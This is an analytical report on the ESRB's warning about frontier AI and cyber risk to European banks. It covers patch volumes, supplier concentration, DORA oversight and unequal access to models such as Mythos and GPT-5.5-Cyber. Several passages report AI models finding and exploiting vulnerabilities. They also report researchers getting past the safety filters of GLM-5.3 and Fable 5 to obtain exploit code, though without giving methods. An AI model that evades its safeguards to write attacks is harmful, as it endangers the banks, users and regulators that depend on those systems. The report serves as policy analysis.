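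The ESRB does not say what the different approach would be, but Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) suggests one. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox, which confines a web page to its own process, several times using variants of the same trick. Mozilla changed the design so that the trick no longer worked, instead of continuing to fix the variants one by one. When it later set AI models to attack the browser, its logs showed many attempts to use this route, which the new design blocked. A bank could similarly separate its payment systems from its office network, so that a vulnerability in one gives no access to the other. Such projects take months or years, and patches keep arriving in the meantime, which is presumably the drawback the ESRB has in mind.

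Ranking has another weakness, because banks base it partly on the software maker's forecast of whether attackers will exploit a vulnerability. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows vulnerabilities in the Anthropic test. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14. Triggering a flaw only crashes the machine, but the model also gained full control through one that Microsoft had put in its lowest category. Xiao and colleagues point out that Microsoft calibrated these ratings to human researchers. A bank that relies on them may therefore delay patches for vulnerabilities that an AI model can exploit.

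The ESRB sees a similar trade-off in the response to incidents. If a bank's security software notices odd commands on a payment server at three in the morning, it can cut the server off at once or wait for an analyst to look. Cutting it off stops an intruder, but if the alarm is false, it stops the bank's payments for no reason. Waiting may give a real intruder another hour inside. An hour hardly mattered when a human attacker needed days to find a way around the network, but it matters more against an AI agent that works continuously and can attack several firms in parallel. Banks will therefore probably automate more of these decisions and have to accept more false alarms.

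### Patches and attacks in 2026

The surge in patches did come, and for some software it was far larger than in the invented example. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in its October update and 1,093 in November, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). A year earlier it had averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix the larger number.

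Only one of the November vulnerabilities, a flaw in the Outlook email program, was already under attack. It scored 6.5 on the usual ten-point severity scale, so a bank that ranked patches by score alone would have fixed it fairly late. A bank that also follows reports of current attacks, as most large banks do, would have fixed it first. Ranking can therefore still work when many patches arrive at once, if banks have good information about what attackers are doing.

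Greig (2026), in *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*, reported that the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal agencies until the end of the month, almost three weeks, to install that patch. The ECB is pressing large euro area banks to patch faster, but CISA's deadline suggests that well-resourced public bodies still take weeks to install patches.

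Attacks show less sign of a surge. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026), a count by a small IT news site, found 5,552 Microsoft vulnerabilities between January and the end of November, 4.7 times the total for 2025. Microsoft had marked 21 of them as exploited, compared with 23 the year before. The exploited share fell from about 2% to less than 0.4%, so defenders reached nearly all of the extra vulnerabilities first.

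This is the best evidence against the ESRB's expectation that attackers would gain first, but it has a serious limitation. Microsoft's label mainly describes the situation when the company publishes a vulnerability, so the count leaves out most attacks that begin after the patch, which are the ones AI speeds up most. The count also covers only one company. Rapid7 (2026), a security firm, found that across many makers' products, confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities rose from 71 cases to 146 in 2025. The spring 2026 models didn't cause that increase, because it came before them, but it means attackers were already getting faster or more numerous. Comparable figures for 2026 would test the ESRB's claim much better than Microsoft's labels do.

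### Whether attackers or defenders gain first

The ESRB expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short to medium term. The case that defenders will benefit more at first is stronger than the ESRB allows. One reason is that selected defenders had access to Mythos Preview from April, before attackers had anything similar. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By its account, GLM-5.3 ended that head start, which therefore lasted about four months, from April to August.

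Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, so they are praising their own company's programme and criticising a competitor's product. However, they found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, which is consistent with Epoch AI encountering no refusals.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers have had the advantage because a program like Firefox is too large to check completely, while an attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months looking for it. That advantage depends on flaws being expensive to find. If a model can cheaply find everything a top human researcher can, the maker can work through the whole program and fix the flaws. Each fix protects every user who updates and destroys the flaw's value to any attacker who had been saving it. Mozilla says it has not seen the models find a vulnerability that an elite human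 could not have found, and concludes that "the defects are finite".

Mozilla's results support this argument. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. It credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of them, which it fixed in Firefox 150, and rated 180 of those as high severity. Some of the bugs it fixed that spring were 15 or 20 years old and had survived years of automated testing. Mozilla rates a bug by the kind of crash it causes and does not usually build an exploit to check, so some of the 180 may be harmless in practice. Even so, Mozilla removed well over a hundred potentially serious vulnerabilities in a single release, months before a comparable model was freely available to attackers.

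Defenders may also be able to rule out certain kinds of flaws entirely, rather than finding flaws one at a time. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs. Such a proof shows that a program cannot fail in a stated way on any input the proof covers, not just on the inputs someone has tested. Writing these proofs used to be so laborious that verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Attackers have no use for such proofs, so this advance in AI benefits only defenders.

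However, a proof covers only the property somebody thought to state. One of the new results is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. The invented banking module could have a proof of that kind and still show customers each other's accounts, because a missing permission check isn't a memory error.

It is harder to say whether the supply of vulnerabilities is running out. Mozilla was still finding plenty in the autumn. Its Firefox version of 27 October contained 167 fixes, 108 of them for high-severity flaws, according to the Japanese news item *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (Security NEXT, 2026). Such counts need care because Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each bug instead of grouping many together, and makers have no duty to number the flaws they find themselves, as Braun and Kerschbaumer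 (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. But 167 in one version is still far above the 2025 level. In November OpenAI said that its newer model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). After nine months of intensive scanning, better models were still finding flaws that earlier ones had missed.

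AI could also be adding new defects to software. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that AI-written code may become too complex for people to understand, in which case new defects could appear as fast as models find old ones. Its claim that the defects are finite assumes this does not happen.

The more important difficulty for a bank is that it has less control over its software than Mozilla does. Mozilla owns its code, had more than 100 people contribute to the repairs, and automatically sends out updates that need only a browser restart. A bank mostly runs other companies' software, some of it decades old, and cannot repair it without them. The open-source maintainers whom Anthropic alerted had patched only a small fraction of the serious flaws by May. Each new patch also adds to the bank's queue, and attackers can use it to find the flaw it fixes.

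The ESRB's order of events is therefore about right for banks but wrong for well-staffed software makers, which gained early and substantially. The ESRB treats both as "defenders", although it lists dependence on vendors among the factors that slow banks down. The distinction matters for policy because giving a bank access to a better model helps it find flaws in its own code, but most of its exposure depends on how quickly its suppliers write patches and how quickly it can install them.

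### The Cyber Resilience Act

EU law puts part of this burden on suppliers. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software products with digital elements on the EU market. Manufacturers must build security into a product's planning, design, development and maintenance, and deal with its vulnerabilities throughout its life. The ESRB notes that the Act also applies to financial firms that put such products on the market.

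The duty to report attacks took effect before the other duties, on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of attackers using a vulnerability in its product must now warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72. Supervisors could learn of attacks sooner as a result, but the notices go to cybersecurity authorities, and a bank benefits only if somebody passes the information on.

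Over time the Act should reduce vulnerabilities in new products and speed up patches for existing ones. It won't speed up banks' own testing, and banks will receive more patches at first as makers become more diligent. Many commercial products also contain open-source software developed outside any commercial activity, which the Act exempts. The Act applies in full only from December 2027, about 18 months after the ESRB adopted the Warning, so banks will spend the first part of the ESRB's transitional period without most of the Act's protection.

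## How an attack on one supplier reaches many financial firms

A bank that patches too late mostly harms itself and its customers. The ESRB says cyber incidents in finance stayed local because attacks rarely succeeded or overlapped, and because a coordinated attack on many firms took a lot of time and money. Cheap automated attacks would disrupt the financial system more in an ordinary month, even if no attacker set out to harm it as a whole. Shared suppliers add a separate danger, because an attack on one of them can make many firms fail on the same day.

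### Separate attacks and shared failures

When disruption becomes more common, simultaneous outages can increase much faster than individual ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of a hundred banks has a 0.5% chance of being offline on any given day, independently of the others. Five or more will be offline together about once in 17 years. If more frequent attacks raise the chance to 2%, this will happen about once every 20 days. A fourfold increase in outages therefore makes days with at least five banks offline about 320 times as frequent. Disruptions that every bank could manage alone can quickly add up across the system, although five small banks offline for a day would not be a crisis, and the ESRB doesn't say how many would be.

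Now suppose that 30 of the hundred banks, still at the lower rate, buy their payment software from one supplier, which fails for one day in five years. Each of the 30 is offline on about ten days in that time instead of nine, a difference its supervisor would hardly notice. But on one of those days, all 30 go offline at once. If banks failed independently, that would practically never happen, even at the higher rate.

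The ESRB gives no figures for this second argument, but notes that the number of firms affected would depend on the flawed product's market share. It counts cloud services, common software, cybersecurity services and the AI models themselves as shared dependencies. The ECB also warned in the autumn about reliance on a few American AI suppliers, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*.

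Suppliers are already a large source of technology failures, though not the main one. Walker (2026) reported in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* that third parties caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report on incidents under DORA.

### Why payment and settlement systems are hard to replace

After two firms agree a trade, clearing establishes what each owes, often through a central counterparty that takes over both sides of the deal. Settlement then moves the money and the securities. A bank can't simply switch to another settlement system when its usual one fails, because the firm it is paying would have to be on that system too, and joining takes new technical links and contracts. In *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*, Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues (2024) describe services without a workable alternative as single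 points of failure. They add that a fallback may not have the capacity for all the firms that plan to use it.

Britain has had two recent outages of this kind. On 14 August 2023, a technical fault stopped the Bank of England's settlement system for six hours. The system handles over £700 billion on an average day. On 18 July 2024, settlement in CHAPS, the British system for large payments, stopped for four hours because Swift, the messaging network it relies on, had a fault. Both times, all payments still settled by the end of the day.

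These cases are reassuring about short outages that leave the records intact. An attacker could do more harm by corrupting the records, because firms can't safely resume payments until they know which balances are right. The Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test found that firms might then be unable to make critical payments on the day they were due.

A payment disruption at one bank can also spread to others, because banks use incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) cites a study by Kotidis and Schreft of a cyberattack on an American technology supplier. The attack left several banks unable to send payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system. Other banks received less money than usual and had to draw on their reserves or borrow, in some cases from the Federal Reserve. The episode resembles the sequence the ESRB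 fears and suggests that central bank lending can contain it.

An attack on a supplier does much less harm in markets where firms have alternatives. In November 2023, ransomware (software that locks a victim's systems until the victim pays) hit ICBC Financial Services, a key clearing firm for some traders in US government bonds. The wider effect was limited because traders had several other ways to buy and sell the bonds.

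### The ION attack of January 2023

The ESRB report's only real example of a shared failure is the CrowdStrike outage, which was an accident. The report does not mention the attack on ION, which is the best-documented attack on a specialised financial supplier.

ION sold software that banks and brokers used to process futures and other derivatives. On 31 January 2023, the company discovered that LockBit, a ransomware group linked to Russia, had infected some of its servers, and it shut off access to some of its services. Staff at one London bank arrived that morning to find the software not working. They reported the problem and waited hours for ION to confirm that the system was down, according to Risk.net's *Hacked off*.

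The attack disrupted the work that follows a trade. Firms could no longer use the software to match trades or track risk and margin, the deposit that a clearing house demands against possible losses. Some staff checked margin requirements and finished end-of-day reports by hand, according to Global Relay's *Cyber attack at financial data group Ion affects derivatives trading*.

The attack hit only 42 clients, but it affected about a fifth of the 67 clearing members of CME, the large American futures exchange, according to WatersTechnology's *One-fifth of CME clearing members hit by Ion hack*. Everyone else's trades reach the clearing house through these members, so the disruption could also extend to their customers.

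The attack also disrupted reporting to the American derivatives regulator, the CFTC. CFTC staff (2023) told affected firms to file their daily reports using best estimates and correct them later. They also postponed the weekly report on traders' positions.

ION's systems were back by the following week, but only after LockBit said the company had paid the ransom, according to American Banker's *Ransomware attack on ION Trading shows markets' vulnerability to hackers*. However, the CFTC was still catching up on its weekly reports more than a month after the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *The Hack That Upended Derivatives Trading Spurs Calls for Action* (2023).

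The Bank of England says the attack did not affect financial stability. Several things probably helped. ION processed trades but did not guarantee them, and the clearing houses that guaranteed them kept working. Most of CME's clearing members escaped the attack, the regulator was flexible about deadlines, and staff could do much of the work by hand.

Manual processing is an unreliable backup because it is slowest when markets are busiest. In September 2022, turmoil in the British government bond market forced some pension investment funds to raise and move collateral quickly. The Bank of England found that custody banks with automated processes managed relatively well, while manual processing caused delays that made the stress worse. If ION had failed in a week like that, its clients would have had to check margin by hand while the amounts changed every hour.

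LockBit attacked ION before frontier AI models existed, so the case is evidence of how much firms depend on a supplier, but it doesn't show what AI adds. AI would most likely add scale. A gang that could attack several suppliers with the effort now needed for one could disable ION and its competitors in the same week, leaving clients with nowhere to move their business.

### The Log4j flaw

An open-source component can spread a flaw further than any supplier can. Log4j, another case the ESRB does not use, is a free library for recording events in Java programs. In December 2021 its maintainers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over a machine by getting it to record a short line of text, for example by typing it into a login box.

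The maintainers had a first patch ready almost immediately but needed several more to fix the problem fully. Finding the library took banks longer, because it was inside many commercial products whose buyers did not know it was there. Each bank had to search its own programs, then wait for its suppliers to search theirs.

Attackers were using the Log4j flaw within hours of its disclosure, and some had started earlier. But an American government review board later reported that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. So a flaw present almost everywhere doesn't cause a systemic crisis by itself. The attacker still has to get from the first machine to something valuable at each firm, which used to take skilled people. AI agents can now do much of that work, so the ESRB has good reason to worry about this step in particular.

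### What supervisors can learn from DORA's registers

When a supplier fails, supervisors need to know quickly which firms depend on it. They should be able to find this in DORA's registers, where financial firms list their contracts for technology services.

The three European Supervisory Authorities have already used the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. According to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), a notice from the securities markets authority, ESMA, they assessed each supplier's systemic importance, its role in firms' critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers could then object before the authorities published their decisions on 18 November 2025.

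The 19 providers on ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, the data companies Bloomberg and LSEG, software makers such as SAP and Oracle, and several consultancies, telecoms companies and data centre operators. ION, Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list.

A designated supplier comes under a lead overseer, which can request information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. The supplier can face financial penalties in some circumstances. The overseer looks at how the supplier handles incident reporting, subcontracting and security, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025). The banks remain responsible for their own risks. WatersTechnology's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* reports that some risk managers doubt how much power EU authorities have over American technology companies, even though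 the list of designated suppliers names EU subsidiaries for some of them.

| Supplier or component | In a bank's register | Under direct EU oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud service from Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Derivatives software from ION | Yes | No |
| AI model bought directly from Anthropic or OpenAI | Yes | No |
| AI model inside another supplier's product | Perhaps, as a subcontracted service | Only indirectly, if that supplier is on the list |
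| Log4j inside a commercial product | Probably not | No |

ION is probably absent because the authorities judge a supplier by its importance to EU finance as a whole, so a company that is vital to one market can fail to qualify. That approach is defensible, since nobody can inspect every supplier closely, but an attack like the one on ION could again begin at a supplier outside direct oversight.

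At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for joining the list in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). DORA (European Union, 2022) requires the authorities to update the list every year and allows suppliers to ask for designation.

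The ESRB points out that the registers cannot give the authorities a complete view of the system, because some firms do not have to keep one. DORA also applies only to the types of firm it lists, and it gives lighter duties to some very small ones, notably insurance intermediaries, according to PwC Legal's *Financial Services*. Each of these firms matters little on its own, but a supplier that sells mainly to them could look much less important than it is.

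The bigger gap is further down the supply chain. A register records contracts, so it leaves out free software such as Log4j, which firms use without signing one. Even a supplier's own supplier may be missing. The Cyber Resilience Act will help somewhat, because it requires makers to list the components in each product. But the list need only cover top-level components, and makers don't have to publish it. If another flaw like the one in Log4j emerged, banks would probably still have to ask their suppliers one by one whether they were affected.

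### Whether cloud providers make banks safer

Concentration also has a benefit that the ESRB leaves out. A large cloud provider controls its own machines and can install one patch for all its customers, whereas each of the forty banks in the earlier example had its own queue. It can also afford more security specialists than almost any bank, and it can test a patch on a few machines before installing it on the rest. The ESRB warns that outside suppliers may be slower to use AI for writing and installing patches. This is plausible for a small software company but unlikely for Google or Microsoft.

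However, there is little evidence for faster patching. The Bank of England says only that outside services may make some firms more resilient in certain areas, and Adeney and colleagues say only that the cloud can make stored data more secure. Neither compares patching times. A bank must still patch the software it installs on rented machines, which is often older and harder to update.

If the cloud reduces failures, it also makes the remaining ones hit many banks at once. In the example of the hundred banks, moving to one provider might cut each bank's bad days from nine in five years to five, but put several of those on the same dates for every bank. A small bank with few technical staff is probably still better off. The system as a whole benefits only if banks can keep essential payments going while the provider is down, and a bank has little reason to pay for that alone when its competitors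 would be offline too.

### Large and small institutions

Small institutions have the most to gain from outside help, because much of the cost of defence is the same whatever the size of the firm. The ESRB counts licences for defensive tools, staffing and dealings with regulators among these fixed costs. If monitoring a network around the clock costs any bank €2 million a year, that is 0.1% of income for a bank that takes in €2 billion and 10% for one that takes in €20 million. The small bank will probably go without, or hire an outside firm that also monitors many of its competitors.

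Specialists are scarce as well as expensive. Access to a better AI model would only partly make up for the shortage, because someone still has to separate real findings from false alarms and decide what to fix first. A large bank can assign a team to that job, while at a small bank it may fall to the same person who installs the patches.

The ESRB's claim about the weakest link is too strong as a general rule. A financial system can usually lose a small bank without much trouble, and the ESRB itself says that most past incidents stayed local. The claim is more convincing in three cases. Many small firms can fail together if they share a supplier, and the Bank of England accepts that their combined effect could be systemic. Adeney and colleagues point out that other banks may cut their connections to a firm they believe attackers have entered, which protects those banks but can interrupt payments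 for customers unconnected to the attack. Customers may also lose confidence in small banks generally.

The ESRB suggests that firms could respond together by extending existing industry schemes to cover frontier AI models. It does not name the schemes or say what they should do. Oakes (2025), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, similarly calls joint action by industry and authorities an important tool in Britain.

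Patch testing is an obvious task for banks to share. When forty banks receive the same update to their online banking module, they could run the basic tests once for everyone, and each bank would then check only its own settings. Small banks would gain most, since they would get the work of specialists they could not hire themselves. Banks could also work together to sort AI findings about software they all use, so that forty teams do not investigate the same false alarm.

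Sharing defensive tools is riskier than sharing test results and warnings. Many firms used Falcon, the defensive program behind the CrowdStrike outage, and one faulty file crashed millions of their Windows computers. A joint scheme that gave every small bank the same AI system, with permission to change the bank's software, would newly expose them all to a single fault in the same way. Test results and warnings carry much less of this risk because each bank still decides for itself what to install.

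## Europe's access to the most capable AI models

A scheme to share defensive AI among European banks works only if the developers and the governments that regulate them let Europeans use the models. The ESRB fears that unequal access between countries could become permanent. In June 2026, two weeks before the General Board adopted the Warning, the US government barred foreigners for 18 days from using Anthropic's two newest models.

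### The first participants

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 as a controlled-access programme, which gives only selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic names eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation. All are based in the United States, and JPMorganChase is the only bank. More than 40 other organisations got access. Partners use the model over the internet, through Anthropic or a cloud provider, and never receive a copy.

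The early users also included American government agencies and the UK's AISI, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Euro area finance ministers and the ECB demanded access. The Next Web reported that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks use every day, and that no European institution could see the findings.

OpenAI was quicker to include Europe. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes the three tiers of its Daybreak programme: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with extra permissions for vetted security staff, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group on 7 May and within days was opening it to the EU, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* (2026). OpenAI judges applicants by their identity, the risk, the intended use and their ability to strengthen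 cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion favours a software maker with millions of users over a small bank.

Anthropic's talks with the EU went more slowly. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that Anthropic declined a meeting that spring with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that by 1 June Anthropic had offered ENISA a place in Glasswing, the first for an EU agency. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries. The ESRB says the programmes eventually included EU institutions, but not in every member state.

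ENISA still had to agree terms. According to Heise, one open question was how much the company could see of EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. It was reasonable to settle this first, because using a foreign company's model on a network may show that company where the network is weak. But part of the delay therefore came from the European side.

### The American order

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strict filters against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5, for selected Glasswing partners, had fewer filters. Three days later the US government sent the company an order, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

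The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either version to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, because American law can treat giving a foreigner controlled technology as an export. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

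The ESRB says this "effectively halted" Glasswing, which slightly overstates the effect. Anthropic kept its other models running. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco, could still use the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA could not.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. A report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's filters prompted the decision. Their method got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all eight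 succeeded. Anthropic opposed the decision and ran these tests itself, but if the results are right, that particular bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

The legal basis was also new. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had consistently held that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. The firm accepts that the models' abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but says there is no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

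Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked the Commerce Department what evidence it had and whether unrestricted models could do the same things (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

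On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations in the United States, and on 30 June it withdrew the order's licence requirement. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to its other partners, including those abroad.

The ESRB published its report a week after the controls ended, but the report describes them as still in force. The order came after the report's data cut-off of 1 June, so the ESRB must have added the passage later in June and then not updated it. When the report came out, the legal barrier was gone, but ENISA still did not have Mythos 5.

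### Access since the summer

ENISA received Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, three months after its release to selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA did not get (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). ENISA also had two OpenAI models (Newman, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026). This is the latest confirmed information as of December 2026.

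| Model | Access in Europe, on the latest reports |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | ENISA, since September |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Not ENISA, as of September |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | The general public, with filters that block searches for vulnerabilities |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | ENISA has both |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Anyone can download it |

The export controls lasted 18 days, but ENISA waited more than three months after the first offer. Negotiations and the gradual return of Mythos 5 probably account for most of that time. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the wait left ENISA without the head start over attackers that Anthropic's American partners got.

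ENISA's access also does little to help banks directly, because ENISA is a cybersecurity agency and doesn't run their systems. A bank outside the programmes can use Fable 5 for ordinary programming, but if it tries to use the model to look for vulnerabilities, the filters are likely to send the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic also sells a code-scanning product that uses its public models.

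### What Europe loses by waiting

The ESRB expects harm in three ways. Firms without the models find their own flaws later than foreign competitors do, a foreign government can use access to apply political pressure, and investors may lose confidence in EU finance and take their business elsewhere.

How much later a bank finds its flaws depends largely on who makes its software, because for bought software the supplier's access to the most capable models matters more than the bank's. Suppose the company that makes the forty banks' online banking module is American and belongs to Glasswing. It finds the missing account check with Mythos, writes a patch and sends it to every customer on the same day, so a bank in Madrid gets the same protection as one in Chicago. If the maker is instead a small French company without access, it may find the flaw months later, and American banks that use the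 module are also exposed until then.

A bank is hurt more by lacking access to these models where it has to find the flaws itself, mainly in software it has written and in how it has set up its network. Large banks write a lot of their own software. JPMorganChase has been able to scan its programs with Mythos since April. According to the ESRB, however, neither developer had made its model available to any EU institution in the first phase.

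The ESRB compares restrictions on AI models with existing restrictions on advanced chips and rare earth minerals. It says a foreign government could use access to the models to coerce the EU, or companies might have to withhold their most advanced features from EU customers. The June order showed that the US government can cut off access within hours. The order is weak evidence of coercion, though, because its stated targets were China and Russia, and American users lost the models too. The European Commission said publicly that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

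The strength of such a threat depends on how far ahead the restricted models are of those that anyone can download. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind, losing access would set European defenders back by about half a year, which would hurt them but not leave them defenceless.

Losing access suddenly could do more damage than never having had it. The order reached Anthropic at 23:21 Frankfurt time on a Friday. A bank that had built Fable 5 into its patch testing would have had to replace it over the weekend, possibly during a busy period for attacks. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that could call the models, and to check legal and security requirements before switching to another model. Wider access to American models would therefore make European banks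 more dependent on American decisions, unless each bank also kept a substitute ready.

The effect on confidence has the least evidence behind it. The ESRB says that weak cyber defences could raise EU firms' funding costs and drive business abroad. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) cites research linking cyberattacks on small banks to deposit withdrawals, but those customers were reacting to an attack. Neither institution cites evidence that investors charge banks more because they lack an AI model. Investors would probably react only if European firms started suffering more successful attacks than firms elsewhere.

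### Unequal access within the EU

In the Warning, the ESRB calls for "adequate and proportionate access" for the EU and its member states. It opposes arrangements that help only some countries or types of firm, because they would fragment the EU's single market in finance.

Suppose banks in six member states can scan their systems with Mythos and banks in the other 21 can't. A company with €50 million to deposit might prefer a bank in one of the six, and banks might lend less to other banks they think are poorly protected. Money that used to move freely across the EU would collect in the better-defended countries. Elsewhere there would be fewer buyers and sellers, so a large trade would move prices more. This is what the ESRB means when it says fragmentation would reduce the market's liquidity and depth. The same could happen between types of firm if banks got access and insurers did not.

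However, equal access could mean that everyone waits for the slowest country. The ESRB considers payment and settlement systems especially hard to replace, which is a good reason to give their operators access first. Small banks in all 27 countries would benefit, since they use the same systems. The word "proportionate" seems to allow priority based on how much depends on each institution. The ESRB's objection is stronger against priority based on nationality or on which government negotiated hardest.

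A European team could also use the models to scan software that many banks use and report any flaws to the developers. This would help firms in every country without giving each of them an account. It would not cover programs that banks write themselves unless the banks handed over their code.

### Whether wider access would reduce the risk

Banco de España argues that firms outside the United States need access to Glasswing or something like it. It says financial firms are so closely connected across borders that an attack through unrepaired flaws in one region could spread to the whole system. It suggests coordinating through the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors global finance. The bank makes this case even though it saw no evidence of an immediate systemic threat from Mythos, and it warns against alarmism.

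Anthropic agrees that many more defenders need such models, but wanted to widen access in stages. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published a week before Fable 5 came out, said that no developer Anthropic knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the best tools. It chose its new partners based on the damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That choice makes sense for finance too, because banks depend heavily on their suppliers' patches.

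The US government argues that a short suspension does less harm than a mistake, because nobody can take back what a hostile state has learned from a model. That is a fair argument for pausing a release while experts test a possible bypass, but a poor one for sorting users by nationality. A licence rule for all foreigners treats a security engineer at the Bundesbank like a Chinese intelligence officer, and it does not cover American criminals.

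More users do mean more chances of misuse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of an employee or intruder misusing any one organisation's access is one in 1,000 per year.

| Organisations with access | Chance of at least one misuse in a year |
| --- | --- |
| 50 (about the size of Glasswing in April) | 5% |
| 200 (about its size after the June expansion) | 18% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

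Choosing users carefully is therefore not enough to keep a large programme safe. But one misuse need not be a disaster, because the model stays on the provider's machines and the provider can watch for suspicious requests, close an account and limit what each user may do. Anthropic plans to give many more organisations Mythos-level abilities for specific defensive tasks, which would suit a bank that only wants to check its own code.

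Adding users also becomes less dangerous over time. In April attackers had no comparable model to download, so every new participant gave them another possible route to Mythos Preview. Once GLM-5.3 was available, they had little reason to break into a vetted bank to use Mythos Preview. Keeping that model from European banks after August would have protected almost nobody, though this argument is weaker for newer models that are still well ahead of those attackers can download.

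Wider access would therefore probably reduce the risk if it came before open-weight models caught up and if providers monitored how their models were used. Even then, a small bank with 200 patches still to install would gain little from learning about more flaws.

### The case for a European model

A model developed and run in the EU would protect European banks from another American order. Banco de España wants Europe to build strong capabilities of its own, partly to have a say in how the world deals with these risks. The ESRB counts only one prominent developer headquartered in the EU, the French company Mistral. Catching up with the American companies would be expensive and slow, and Europe would need access to foreign models in the meantime.

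Running an open-weight model on European machines would be quicker, and no foreign government could switch it off. But such models lag behind the best closed ones, and several of the strongest come from China, so a bank would want to check one carefully before giving it access to its systems. The lag may be tolerable for defence. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox, so it should be able to find many of the flaws in an ordinary bank's software.

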